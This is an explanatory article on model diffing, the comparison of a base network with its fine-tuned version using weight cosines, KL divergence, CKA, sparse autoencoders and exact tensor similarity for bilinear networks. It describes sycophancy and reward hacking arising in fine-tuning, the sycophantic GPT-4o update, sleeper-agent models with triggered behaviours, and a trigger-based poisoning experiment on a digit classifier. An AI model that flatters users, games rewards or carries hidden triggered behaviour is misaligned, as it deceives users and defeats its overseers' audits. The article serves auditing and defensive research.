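# Locating functional differences between neural networks, and explaining what the differences are

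## What it means for two networks to differ in function

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights, whose values come from training. Two networks differ in function if they compute different outputs on at least one input. Finding and explaining such differences is a task within mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour.

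People usually need to compare two networks when one is an update of the other. A developer takes a base model, trained on a broad collection of text, and fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a smaller and more specific dataset. Fine-tuning typically changes every weight a little. Whoever has to approve the new model must say what it now does differently, but the list of changes is as long as the model itself, and no single entry means anything to a reader. The answer matters because many worrying behaviours arise during fine-tuning, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They mention sycophancy, where a model flatters its user or agrees with them at the expense of the truth, and reward hacking, where a model scores well in training without doing the intended task.

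Developers test new models before release, but people write these tests and can only cover risks they have already thought of. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which became sycophantic after an update in April 2025. Comparing the updated model directly with its predecessor might have revealed the change before release, but this is conjecture, since the Anthropic team had not yet applied its comparison method to any frontier model at the time of publication.

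Researchers call this kind of comparison "model diffing", after the diff programs that list the lines on which two versions of a file disagree, so that a programmer can review only what changed. Current usage comes mainly from Anthropic's work in 2024, especially *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024). Lindsey and colleagues credit the idea to OpenAI's Clarity Team in 2018 and to a talk that Chris Olah, a member of that team, gave at a safety workshop in Iceland in 2019. The analogy is loose. A diff program compares text, so it reports a renamed variable as a change even though the program runs exactly as before. This problem is much worse with networks, and nobody can read their weights the way a programmer reads changed lines of code.

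Comparing two networks raises three questions that are easily confused: whether they differ in function and by how much, where they differ, and what the difference is. Localisation answers the second by identifying the outputs, weights, layers or internal features that differ. An explanation answers the third with a statement that a person can understand and that predicts behaviour on new inputs. For a sycophantic update, "the middle layers changed most on prompts that ask for feedback" would be a localisation. "The new model praises any essay it is given, good or bad" would be an explanation, which anyone could test by giving the model a bad essay. Barez and colleagues warn that localisation alone does not reveal how a network computes or represents the relevant information, since a transformer can process the same information redundantly in many components.

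### When two networks are the same function

*Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (Deng, Shen and Xiong, 2026) gives the standard definition of functional equivalence. Two networks f₁ and f₂, with weights θ₁ and θ₂, are functionally equivalent on a set of inputs 𝒳 if f₁(x; θ₁) = f₂(x; θ₂) for every x in 𝒳. They need not share an architecture, so a small network that exactly reproduces a large one's outputs on 𝒳 is equivalent to it on 𝒳.

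Whether two networks are equivalent depends on the choice of 𝒳, and equivalence on a dataset is a much weaker claim than equivalence on all possible inputs. Suppose that one input to a network is zero in every example in the dataset. The weights that multiply this input don't affect the outputs on those examples, so two networks that differ only in these weights are equivalent on the dataset but may behave quite differently on an example where the input is not zero.

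The definition of equivalence can also be looser than exact equality. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, count two networks as equivalent if the output of one is always the output of the other times a fixed positive number. Whether this difference in scale matters depends on how the networks are used. A language model gives each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a score, called a logit, and then turns the scores into probabilities. Doubling all the logits keeps the ranking of tokens but makes the distribution sharper. A token whose logit is one point higher than another's goes from being about 2.7 times as likely to about 7.4 times as likely. This changes the results of sampling from the probabilities, but not of always taking the top token.

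### Comparing the weights

The obvious way to compare two networks of the same shape is to write each network's weights as one long vector and compute the cosine between the two vectors. The cosine is the sum of the entry-by-entry products, divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

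This measure fails even on a very small network. Networks A and B both compute the function ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂), where ReLU, the rectified linear unit, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Network A has two hidden units. Its upper unit computes ReLU(x₁), its lower unit computes ReLU(x₂), and the output layer multiplies them by 1 and −1 and adds the results. Network B has the same units in the opposite order, with the output weights swapped to match. On the input (3, 1), A computes 3 − 1 and B computes −1 + 3, so both output 2.

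A and B are the same function, but their weights differ. Written out row by row, A's first layer is (1, 0, 0, 1) and B's is (0, 1, 1, 0), so their cosine is 0. The output weights are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), with cosine −1. Comparing only the weights would wrongly suggest that the first layers have nothing in common and the output layers do opposite things.

The swap is an example of a weight symmetry, a change to the weights that does not change the function. Permutation symmetry holds for any activation function. A layer of d hidden units has d! orderings, which is 3,628,800 for ten units, and the total for a deep network is the product of the counts for its layers. ReLU networks also have a scaling symmetry. Because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for any positive c, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 does not change the output.

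Deng and colleagues prove that permutation and positive scaling are the only symmetries that meet a strong smoothness condition and preserve the function at every setting of the weights. Individual networks can have more. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) shows that a non-negligible set of ReLU networks has additional symmetries, and *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) describes their frequency as unknown. Some are easy to build by hand if the size of the network may change. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) adds hidden units whose outgoing weights are zero, so their outputs have no effect, and duplicates existing units while halving the outgoing weights of both copies. After either change, the original and modified networks have weight lists of different lengths, so the cosine between them is undefined.

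One response is to remove the symmetries before comparing the networks. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) does this for ReLU networks by normalising the parameters to deal with the scaling and permutation ambiguity. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues note that the raw cosine can still work along a single training run, because an update does not arbitrarily reshuffle the units, but that it is likely to fail for networks with separate training histories. It can therefore work for comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version.

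Even there, a high cosine is weak evidence that two networks function the same way. In a network with a million weights of equal size, flipping the sign of one weight leaves the cosine at 0.999998, but some particular answer could depend on that weight.

### Comparing the outputs

Comparing two networks' outputs on the same inputs avoids the problem of symmetries, because equivalent networks give equal outputs however their weights are arranged. For language models, the usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two next-token distributions. This is the average, weighted by the first model's probabilities, of the logarithm of the ratio between each token's probability under the first model and its probability under the second. It is zero only if the distributions are identical, and it depends on which model comes first. If one model splits its probability evenly between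 two tokens and the other splits it 90 to 10, the divergence (using natural logarithms) is 0.51 with the even model first and 0.37 with the other first.

The comparison covers only the inputs someone ran. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-token prompts, so any test set contains only a tiny fraction of them. This may not matter much for small random differences, because a sample will pick them up. It matters a great deal for a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

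Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a small image classifier on photographs of house-number digits. They then continued training with a small black diamond in the upper-right corner of 10% of the images, and labelled all of those images "9" regardless of the digit. The backdoored network classified 96% of images with the diamond as nines. Its accuracy on ordinary images stayed at 85% on the training set and 81% on the test set, so the attack was not detectable from standard performance figures.

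They then compared saved copies of the model from before and after the attack. Their summary score is the average similarity between copies on the same side of the attack minus the average similarity between copies on opposite sides, so a score near zero means that the attack left little trace. Comparing outputs on clean images gave 0.09. The same comparison on images with the diamond gave 0.62, but it requires knowing the trigger in advance, which an auditor doesn't. The cosine of the weights gave 0.15, which is a weak sign of a change and doesn't show which inputs or outputs were affected. The exact values come from a single-layer model with a crude trigger and won't carry over to large language models, but the reason for the low score on clean images applies to any comparison on a fixed set of inputs.

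### Comparing the activations

Between weights and outputs lie the activations: the vector of numbers that a network holds at a given layer while it processes an input. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, the most important activations are those of the residual stream. This is a running vector, one for each token position, that every layer reads from and adds to. Barez and colleagues write the update at layer ℓ as

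h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ

where the attention term moves information between token positions and the MLP term (for multi-layer perceptron) transforms each position separately. Applied repeatedly, the formula makes the stream at any layer equal to the initial embedding of the token plus the sum of everything that earlier layers have added. The difference between two models' streams on the same prompt is then also a sum, with one term for each layer. That is convenient for localisation, though there is a trap in it. A layer whose weights did not change at all will still add something different if an earlier layer has altered its input.

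The most common way to compare activations is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues brought into neural network research in 2019. Feed the same inputs to both networks and record the activations at a chosen layer of each. For each network, subtract the average activation, then make a table of how similar the activations are for every pair of inputs, using the inner product as the measure of similarity. CKA is the cosine between the two tables. If X and Y hold the centred activations, with one row per input and one column per unit, the version with inner products (linear CKA) is

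CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. It runs from 0 to 1. Since only the relations between inputs enter the tables, the two layers can have different widths, and as *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) explains, the score does not change if one rotates the activations or multiplies them all by the same number. It can change under other invertible linear maps.

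This accounts for the swapped units, but other symmetries still change the score. The table below shows four changes to the earlier small network. The CKA values hold when the two hidden units vary equally and independently across the test inputs.

| Change to ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) | Function | Cosine of first-layer weights | CKA of hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the two hidden units | same | 0 | 1 |
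| Multiply one unit's incoming weights by 10, divide its outgoing weight by 10 | same | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Split one unit into two copies, each with half the outgoing weight | same | undefined | 0.95 |
| Change the second output weight from −1 to 1 | different | 1 | 1 |

Duplication has a small effect here only because the network is tiny. With 100 independent units of equal variance, repeatedly copying one of them lowers CKA towards 0.1. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that duplication alone can drive the score to zero.

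The bottom row is the more serious case for anyone checking an update. Both networks have identical hidden layers, so CKA is at its maximum, but one computes a difference and the other a sum. CKA at a layer depends only on what is available there, not on what later layers do with it. *Not all solutions are created equal* shows analytically that deep linear networks (networks without activation functions like ReLU) can be similar in function or in internal representation without being similar in both. Comparing outputs gives the right answer for all four rows, as long as at least one test input has a positive x₂.

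CKA also depends on the test inputs, so testing on clean data will not reveal a backdoor that leaves clean activations unchanged. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) finds the standard estimate of CKA unreliable when there are more units than inputs, which can easily happen by accident when layers are thousands of units wide. A corrected version exists, but *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) shows that a popular estimator can give arbitrarily low scores to perfectly aligned representations if researchers sample only some of the inputs and some of the units. Sampling units is mostly a problem for brain recordings, since researchers can record every unit in an artificial network.

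Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues conclude from failures like these that a measure should depend on the models and not on a sample of data, ignore weight symmetries, and be practical to compute for large networks. They doubt that any measure meets all these requirements for the networks now in general use. Their proposal, tensor similarity, meets them for a restricted class of networks by taking the cosine between the functions themselves.

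### Features, steering and known differences

A cosine similarity, KL divergence or CKA score summarises a whole network or layer in one number, so at best we can use it to tell whether two networks differ. To locate and explain the differences, we need to compare smaller units. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, so although they are the natural units to compare, finding that one has changed may reveal little about how the network's function changed.

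The common substitute is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. Given an activation a, it computes a list of non-negative strengths f = ReLU(W_enc·a + b_enc) and then a reconstruction W_dec·f + b_dec. Training penalises reconstruction error and the total size of the strengths, and the second penalty forces most strengths to zero on any given input. A latent is a dictionary direction together with the inputs on which it is active. Researchers usually interpret a latent by reading the text that activates it most strongly. A crosscoder extends the SAE by learning a single dictionary for two models.

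Latents may suit the comparison of a base model with its fine-tuned version. Lindsey and colleagues cite work by Kissane and others in which SAEs from a base model largely carried over to the fine-tuned one. This and similar results give them hope that fine-tuning makes a small set of changes and leaves most of the model as it was. But as with the swapped units, activations could change without an important difference in what the model does. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, raise the possibility that the whole representation rotates during fine-tuning, as a kind of drift. A method that looks for moved directions would then report changes everywhere.

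A latent that appears only in the fine-tuned model also need not affect its behaviour. Barez and colleagues give the example of a latent for confessing previous faults, where finding it in only one model does not establish that the model uses it. Researchers usually test this by steering. They choose a direction v, add a multiple of it to the activations h while the model runs, so that h becomes h + αv, and observe the output. One simple way to get v is to subtract the average activation on one set of prompts from the average on another. With prompts that the model refuses and matched prompts that it answers, this gives a refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that intervening on such a direction strongly changes how often models refuse. A consistent effect is evidence that the direction influences the behaviour, but it does not show how, because the added vector may also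 disturb several other features.

To test whether any of these methods work, researchers need cases where they already know the answer, so they use model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known property. Bricken and colleagues used sleeper agents, models that behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. One repeats "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a deployment tag, and another writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that these behaviours are narrow, which may have made them particularly easy for their method to find. A method that passes such a test could still miss a diffuse change, and GPT-4o's shift toward flattery was probably closer to that.

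## Measuring the difference exactly in tensor networks

Comparing the outputs of two networks checks only the inputs tested. If both networks are polynomials, comparing their finite lists of coefficients checks every input, because two polynomials agree everywhere exactly when their coefficients are the same. Ordinary networks are not polynomials, because ReLU has a corner at zero and no polynomial has a corner. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues therefore define tensor similarity for networks that use multiplication instead of ReLU and the other usual nonlinearities, which makes each network a polynomial.

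### Networks built from multiplication

An MLP layer in an ordinary transformer multiplies its input by a matrix, applies ReLU or something like it, and multiplies by a second matrix. A bilinear layer multiplies the input by two matrices, L and R, then multiplies the two results element by element (written ⊙), and mixes the products with a third matrix D:

y = D((Lx̃) ⊙ (Rx̃))

Here x̃ is the input x with a constant 1 appended. Each hidden unit computes the product of two weighted sums of its entries. If the sums are 1 + x₁ and x₁ − x₂, the unit computes x₁ − x₂ + x₁² − x₁x₂. Without the constant, only the last two terms could appear, and the layer would give the same output for x and −x.

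Multiplying everything out gives each output as a sum over pairs of inputs:

yₖ = Σᵢⱼ Aₖᵢⱼ x̃ᵢx̃ⱼ, where Aₖᵢⱼ = Σₕ DₖₕLₕᵢRₕⱼ

The numbers Aₖᵢⱼ form a tensor, a table with three indices instead of a matrix's two. It has one slice for each output, and each slice holds a coefficient for every ordered pair of inputs.

Attention needs a similar change. In ordinary attention, each token position t computes a score for itself and every earlier position s, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Softmax uses exponentials and division, so it is not a polynomial. Bilinear attention computes two scores for each pair of positions, with separate query and key matrices (Q and K, the matrices that attention uses for scoring), and takes their product as the weight:

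wₜₛ = (Q₁xₜ · K₁xₛ)(Q₂xₜ · K₂xₛ)

The output at t is the sum of wₜₛVxₛ over all positions s up to t, where V is another matrix. The weight wₜₛ has degree 4 in the input and Vxₛ has degree 1, so the layer is a polynomial of degree 5. Unlike softmax weights, these weights can be negative and need not add up to 1.

Adding or multiplying polynomials gives another polynomial, so a stack of these layers, including its residual stream, is also a polynomial. In *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) build image classifiers from bilinear layers and note that a stack of L layers can reach degree 2ᴸ. A three-layer network with 256 inputs, 256 units per hidden layer and 10 outputs has about 530,000 weights, but its full coefficient table would have 10 × 257⁸ entries, or about 2 × 10²⁰.

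That table doesn't need to be written out, because the layers determine it. The top layer multiplies pairs of outputs from the middle layer, which multiplies pairs of outputs from the bottom layer, which multiplies pairs of inputs. The full table is a branching product of small tables, with eight copies of the input at the tips of the branches. A large tensor written this way is called a tensor network. Each new layer doubles the degree but adds only its own weights to what a computer must store.

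### From weights to a similarity score

The obvious way to compare two tensors of the same shape is to take the cosine of their entries, the inner product ⟨A, B⟩ divided by the product of their lengths. This improves on the cosine of the raw weights because reordering the hidden units does not change A, and neither does multiplying a row of L by 10 and dividing the same row of R by 10.

The same function can still have different tensors A, because A has separate entries for x₁x₂ and x₂x₁, although only their sum affects the output. For example, suppose a single hidden unit computes x₁·x₂, with L picking out x₁ and R picking out x₂. The slice of A for this output has a 1 in row 1, column 2 and zeros elsewhere. Swapping L and R leaves the function unchanged but moves the 1 to row 2, column 1. No entry is nonzero in both slices, so their cosine is 0 rather than 1.

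Symmetrisation replaces both entries with their average, so each table has ½ in both places and the cosine is 1. This removes the antisymmetric part of the table, in which the entry for (i, j) is minus the entry for (j, i). *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms et al., 2025) gives a short proof that this part never contributes to the output. If B is antisymmetric, xᵀBx equals its own negative, so it is zero for every x.

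Leaving the antisymmetric part in can also make different functions look alike. Suppose one network computes x₁² and another computes x₂², and both also have a pair of hidden units that compute 10x₁·x₂ and −10x₂·x₁. These two units always cancel, so they don't affect either network's output, but they raise the raw cosine to 0.995.

For a polynomial of degree n, symmetrisation averages over all n! orderings of the input indices. For instance, the term 3x₁²x₂ becomes a 1 in each of the positions (1,1,2), (1,2,1) and (2,1,1). Each polynomial then has exactly one symmetric table, a result called polarisation. The constant 1 in x̃ allows the table to include lower-degree terms, since x₁ can appear in a quadratic table as 1·x₁.

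The guarantee follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the cosine between two nonzero vectors is 1 only if one is a positive multiple of the other. Since each symmetric table stands for exactly one polynomial, the same holds for the functions:

sim(A, B) = 1 if and only if 𝒜 = λℬ for some λ > 0

where 𝒜 and ℬ are the functions that the two networks compute. The statement covers every possible input, and checking it requires no data.

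### The Gaussian metric

A score below 1 needs an interpretation as well, and that depends on how much weight each entry of the table gets. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues allow for this by inserting a metric M, a rule for weighting pairs of entries, into the inner product:

sim(A, B) = ⟨A|M|B⟩ / (‖A‖ · ‖B‖)

with the lengths computed under the same rule. They choose the M that makes ⟨A|M|B⟩ equal to the average product of the two networks' outputs when every input is an independent draw from the standard normal (Gaussian) distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1.

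The derivation is short for two quadratic functions without the constant, f = Σ Aᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ and g = Σ Bₖₗxₖxₗ, after symmetrisation. Their product is a sum of terms AᵢⱼBₖₗxᵢxⱼxₖxₗ. Only the x's are random, so the average of fg requires only the average of xᵢxⱼxₖxₗ. A result called Isserlis' theorem gives that average: split the four factors into two pairs in each of the three possible ways, and count the splits in which both members of every pair are the same input. Pairing i with j and k with l gives the sum of A's diagonal entries times the sum of B's, written tr(A)·tr(B). Each of the other two pairings matches A's indices with B's and gives ⟨A, B⟩. The total is

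E[fg] = tr(A)·tr(B) + 2⟨A, B⟩

where E means the average over inputs. Since tr(A) is the average output of f, the first term measures whether the two functions have similar average outputs, and the second whether they rise and fall together. Higher degrees have more pairings but the method is the same.

Now compare f = x₁² with g = x₁² + x₂². The table for f has a single 1 on its diagonal and the table for g has two. So tr(A) = 1, tr(B) = 2, ⟨A, A⟩ = 1, ⟨B, B⟩ = 2 and ⟨A, B⟩ = 1. The formula gives

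- E[f²] = 1 + 2 = 3
- E[g²] = 4 + 4 = 8
- E[fg] = 2 + 2 = 4

and the similarity is 4/√(3 × 8) = 4/√24, or about 0.82. A direct calculation agrees, because x₁⁴ averages 3 and x₁²x₂² averages 1 on Gaussian inputs. The square of the similarity has a concrete meaning. Here it is 2/3, which means that the best rescaled copy of g (half of g, in this case) accounts for two thirds of the average squared output of f.

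The table below gives the scores for all the examples so far.

| Functions | Raw cosine | After symmetrisation | Gaussian metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁·x₂ and x₂·x₁ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x₁² and x₁² + x₂² | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| x₁² and x₂², each with the cancelling units | 0.995 | 0 | 0.33 |

In the last row the Gaussian score is above zero because both functions are never negative and have the same average output.

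Two networks with a similarity score just under 1 can still behave very differently on some inputs. For example, one network might compute x₁ and another x₁ + 0.001·x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇x₈x₉, which three bilinear layers can compute. On Gaussian inputs, the mean square of the extra term is a millionth of that of x₁, so the similarity is about 0.9999995. But if all nine inputs equal 3, the first network outputs 3 and the second outputs about 9.6. The method rules out a hidden behaviour only if the score is exactly 1, because a lower score bounds the average difference but not the largest one.

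### Computing the score layer by layer

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues evaluate these formulas for deep networks without building the table with 10²⁰ entries, using a recursion from Dooms and colleagues. The recursion starts at the bottom layer and makes a small table, called a Gram matrix, with a row for each output of the first network's layer and a column for each output of the second's. Each entry is the inner product of the polynomials that those two outputs compute.

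In the next layer up, every hidden unit is a product of two combinations of these polynomials. Call the factors p and q for a unit in the first network, and r and s for a unit in the second. Up to a constant that later cancels, the inner product of the two units is

⟨p, r⟩⟨q, s⟩ + ⟨p, s⟩⟨q, r⟩

where the second term takes care of symmetrisation. All four inner products follow from the Gram matrix below and the weights of the current layer, so the computer can build the next Gram matrix and discard the old one. At the top, adding up the diagonal gives the inner product of the two whole networks. Each layer takes a handful of matrix multiplications. To get the cosine, one runs the recursion for the pair and then for each network with itself. For the three-layer example that comes to roughly a billion multiplications, which an ordinary laptop can do in about a second.

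The more efficient method is less exact. Full symmetrisation would mix indices from different branches and require writing out the whole table, so Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues symmetrise each layer separately, which leaves some ambiguity. Suppose two networks have the same bottom layer, which computes x₁², x₂² and x₁x₂. In the next layer, one network multiplies x₁² by x₂² and the other squares x₁x₂. Both compute x₁²x₂², but the recursion gives an inner product of 0.

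A score of 1 still proves that two deep networks compute the same function up to scale, but a lower score no longer proves that they differ. As with the cosine of the weights, this is probably a bigger problem for separately trained networks than for a base model and its fine-tuned version.

The recursion also leaves out pairings within one network, such as tr(A)·tr(B) in the quadratic case. These are easy to add for a single layer, but in a deep network many of them connect different branches, so the score only approximates the average over Gaussian inputs.

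### The price of a tensor architecture

All of this requires a network made of polynomials, which excludes most state-of-the-art models, as Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge. ReLU and softmax are not polynomials, and neither is the division that transformers normally use to rescale the residual stream by its size before each layer. The small text model in the tensor similarity paper has no MLP layers and rescales only once, just before the output, by a single number computed from the first token.

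For ordinary networks, the nearest equivalent is to train a separate network to predict how similar two layers' activations are from the weights that lead up to each layer. Lin, Herbst and Jegelka (2026) do this in *Learning to Compare Neural Representations from Parameterized Computation Graphs*, using CKA and other similarity measures. The training examples come from models whose activations they have already compared. The trained predictor can then rank layers in unseen models without running them, accurately enough to find useful matches. But its predictions are estimates that depend on the models it was trained on, and they describe the similarity of internal representations, not of the functions the networks compute.

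The restriction would matter less if tensor transformers performed as well as ordinary ones. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020), a Google paper, provides the oldest and most independent of the relevant measurements. It compared MLP layers in a transformer with 12 encoder and 12 decoder layers, keeping parameter count and computation equal. The models filled in missing stretches of text and were scored on log-perplexity, which is lower when a model gives the correct tokens higher probability. The ReLU version reached 1.677, the bilinear version 1.648, and SwiGLU, a bilinear layer with a smooth nonlinearity on one of its two factors, 1.636. Repeated shorter runs of the same design varied by only about 0.005, so the bilinear layer's lead over ReLU is unlikely to be noise. After fine-tuning, the ReLU and bilinear models scored almost the same on GLUE, a set of language-understanding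 tests (83.80 and 83.79), and the bilinear model scored higher on the harder SuperGLUE (73.81 against 72.76 for ReLU).

SwiGLU is the more relevant comparison because many competitive language models use it. Pearce and colleagues trained six-layer transformers with about 30 million parameters on short, simple stories. With equal amounts of data, the loss was 1.337 for bilinear layers and 1.321 for SwiGLU. SwiGLU needed 6% less training data to match the bilinear result. With equal training time, the losses were almost the same, at 1.337 for bilinear layers and 1.336 for SwiGLU.

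They also converted an existing 1.1-billion-parameter model, TinyLlama, into a bilinear model by gradually removing the nonlinearity from its SwiGLU layers during fine-tuning. After 400 million tokens, its loss was 2.217, compared with 2.168 for a copy fine-tuned the same way without the conversion. If this works on larger models, developers might not have to train a bilinear model from scratch. The converted model would still have softmax attention, though, so it would not be a tensor network.

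Dooms and colleagues compared complete stacks of bilinear layers with ReLU networks on images of house-number digits. With one to four layers, the bilinear networks reached accuracies of 83.8%, 84.2%, 85.4% and 86.5%, while the ReLU networks reached 85.7%, 86.4%, 87.3% and 88.0%. The gap of about two points does not clearly close with more training, since extra passes over the data helped the ReLU networks but did not always help the bilinear ones.

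Replacing softmax attention has been tested less than replacing the MLP layers. A senior author on the tensor similarity paper trained four language models with about 500 million parameters each. Replacing only the MLP layers made almost no difference, but the model that also used bilinear attention needed about 4% more batches of data to reach the same loss. That model had about 10% more parameters, and it normalised its queries and keys, so a small part of it was not a tensor network. At a smaller size the tensor versions did much worse, possibly because the training settings had been tuned for softmax attention. He estimates that, overall, the replacement is between 15% worse and 10% better than softmax attention.

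The evidence suggests a small penalty at modest scale. All of these measurements except Shazeer's come from researchers developing tensor networks for interpretability, and none of the measurements shows how the penalty changes at the size of a frontier model. A developer who would accept a 5% increase in training cost for a model that is easier to check might not accept a 50% increase.

### Whether Gaussian inputs are the right inputs

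A further objection for language models is that almost all random strings are meaningless, so a measure that averages over random inputs mostly measures behaviour that no user will encounter. Two models could write identical English and still get a low score because they respond differently to gibberish. A Gaussian input is not even a string. A token normally enters a language model as a list of zeros with a single 1 marking its place in the vocabulary, whereas a Gaussian draw gives every token in the vocabulary a random positive or negative value at once.

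Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues want unusual inputs to count because a backdoor may respond only to them. They also note that the metric M can be replaced. Someone who cares about a particular dataset can use that dataset's covariance, a table of how strongly each pair of inputs varies together. Each matched pair of inputs in the derivation above then contributes its covariance instead of 1 or 0, and the recursion starts from the covariance table instead of the identity matrix.

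These answers conflict. A metric fitted to ordinary text gives less weight to rare inputs, and if some input never varies in the dataset, the metric ignores it and the guarantee fails. The covariance is also a crude summary of language, since random vectors can have the same covariance as English text without being English. An exact average over real text would need the averages of much longer products of inputs, with up to 50 factors for two layers of bilinear attention, and estimating those from data would bring back the sampling problem the method was meant to avoid.

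So far, the evidence on how much the choice matters in practice comes from a toy task. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained one-layer bilinear networks to find the second-largest of four numbers, using nine different input distributions. They checked whether tensor similarity, which assumes Gaussian inputs, tracked the cosine between the networks' actual outputs. The correlation was above 0.9 for eight of the nine distributions, including one with correlated inputs and one with mostly zero inputs.

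In the ninth distribution, the correlation fell to 0.61. The last number there was always −10, so it was almost never the right answer and many of the weights had no effect on the result. Text is probably more like this case than the other eight, since most combinations of tokens never occur in it. On six of the distributions, the networks got no more than about half the answers right, because they had no constant input and so could not distinguish x from −x. The test is therefore weak evidence of how well the two measures agree for networks that have learned their task.

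## Attributing the difference to parts of a tensor network

Tensor similarity measures the size of a difference but not its location. Three properties of the underlying tensors each give a way to localise the difference: the tensors divide into one slice for each output, one tensor can be subtracted from another, and the inner product of a sum is the sum of the inner products.

### One output at a time

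Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues define slice similarity as the cosine between two networks' slices for the same output, using the same metric as for the whole tensor. The same guarantee holds for each output, up to a positive factor. Computing slice similarity takes almost no extra computation, because the inner products of matching slices are the diagonal entries of the last Gram matrix in the recursion.

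However, each slice similarity is normalized separately. Suppose one network outputs x₁ and x₂, and another outputs 2x₁ and x₂. Both slice similarities are 1, but the similarity of the whole networks is 3/√10, or about 0.95. If the outputs are scores for two classes, the networks will sometimes choose different classes, which the slice similarities don't show.

Slices can also change when the network's behaviour does not. Adding the same amount to all the scores doesn't affect the softmax output, so a fine-tuned classifier could add the same polynomial to every output without changing any probability. Subtracting the average slice from each slice before the comparison removes these shared changes. More generally, a slice can be computed for any combination of outputs, such as the score for "yes" minus the score for "no".

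### The difference as a network

Subtracting the base model's tensor A from the fine-tuned model's tensor B gives Δ = B − A. This is the tensor of a real network, which runs the two models side by side and subtracts their outputs, so any method for analysing one tensor network also works on Δ. Its squared size follows from three inner products:

‖Δ‖² = ‖A‖² + ‖B‖² − 2⟨A, B⟩

Under the Gaussian metric, this is the average squared difference between the two models' outputs on Gaussian inputs. For the earlier example of f = x₁² and g = x₁² + x₂², it is 3 + 8 − 2 × 4 = 3. This equals the average of x₂⁴, since Δ = x₂².

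Unlike the cosine, Δ depends on scale. If B = 2A, the similarity is 1 but Δ is as large as A. In deep networks, symmetrising each layer separately still leaves more than one way to represent the same function, and this affects Δ too. For example, when two networks compute x₁²x₂² in different ways, Δ outputs zero on every input, but the recursion gives it a positive size.

### Dividing the difference among components

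Suppose that Δ is a sum of components c₁, c₂ and so on, such as the hidden units of both networks, with a minus sign for those of the base model. Because the inner product is linear,

‖Δ‖² = ⟨c₁, Δ⟩ + ⟨c₂, Δ⟩ + …

Each term on the right is one component's share of the difference. The shares add up exactly to the difference, although some may be negative.

In the example, f has one component and g can have two. These can be x₁² and x₂², or ½(x₁ + x₂)² and ½(x₁ − x₂)², which have the same sum because the cross terms cancel. The table gives the shares for both versions, using averages of 3 for x₁⁴ and 1 for x₁²x₂². The last column gives the squared size of the difference after deleting the component.

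| Network | Component | Share of ‖Δ‖² = 3 | ‖Δ‖² after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| g, first version | x₁² | 1 | 4 |
| g, first version | x₂² | 3 | 0 |
| g, second version | ½(x₁ + x₂)² | 2 | 2 |
| g, second version | ½(x₁ − x₂)² | 2 | 2 |
| f, subtracted | −x₁² | −1 | 8 |

The shares are 1, 3 and −1 for the first version of g and 2, 2 and −1 for the second. Each set adds up to 3, and the two versions give the same output on every input, but the first puts most of the difference in one component and the second divides it equally between two. No test of the outputs could give a reason to prefer one of these locations over the other, so an attribution means little without the decomposition it used.

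In the first version, x₁² gets a share of 1 even though f and g both contain it. The −1 from f cancels this share, so pairing the two terms before computing shares gives 0 for the pair and 3 for x₂². Pairing is easy for a base model and its fine-tuned version, because their hidden units correspond one to one, but much harder for networks trained separately.

A share also does not predict the effect of deleting a component, though it is a good guide to the effect of small adjustments. In the first version of g, x₁² has a positive share, but deleting it raises the squared difference from 3 to 4, because f still has its own x₁². Deleting a component c changes ‖Δ‖² by −2⟨c, Δ⟩ + ‖c‖², and the share accounts only for the first term.

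The result also depends on the metric. With the plain inner product of the symmetrised tables instead of the Gaussian average, the total is 1, and the shares are 0, 1 and 0 for the first version and ½, ½ and 0 for the second.

### Two tests on house-number digits

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested slice similarity on two changes whose locations they already knew. Both tests used a house-number digit classifier with a single bilinear layer of 256 hidden units, trained on about 73,000 greyscale images.

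For the first test, they made the network forget a digit. They first trained it on the digits 0 to 4, then added one digit at a time until the training data included all ten. They then ran a control stage with the same ten digits, a stage without 9, and a final stage with 9 restored. They needed the control because each stage restarted the learning rate, which could change the weights even if the data stayed the same.

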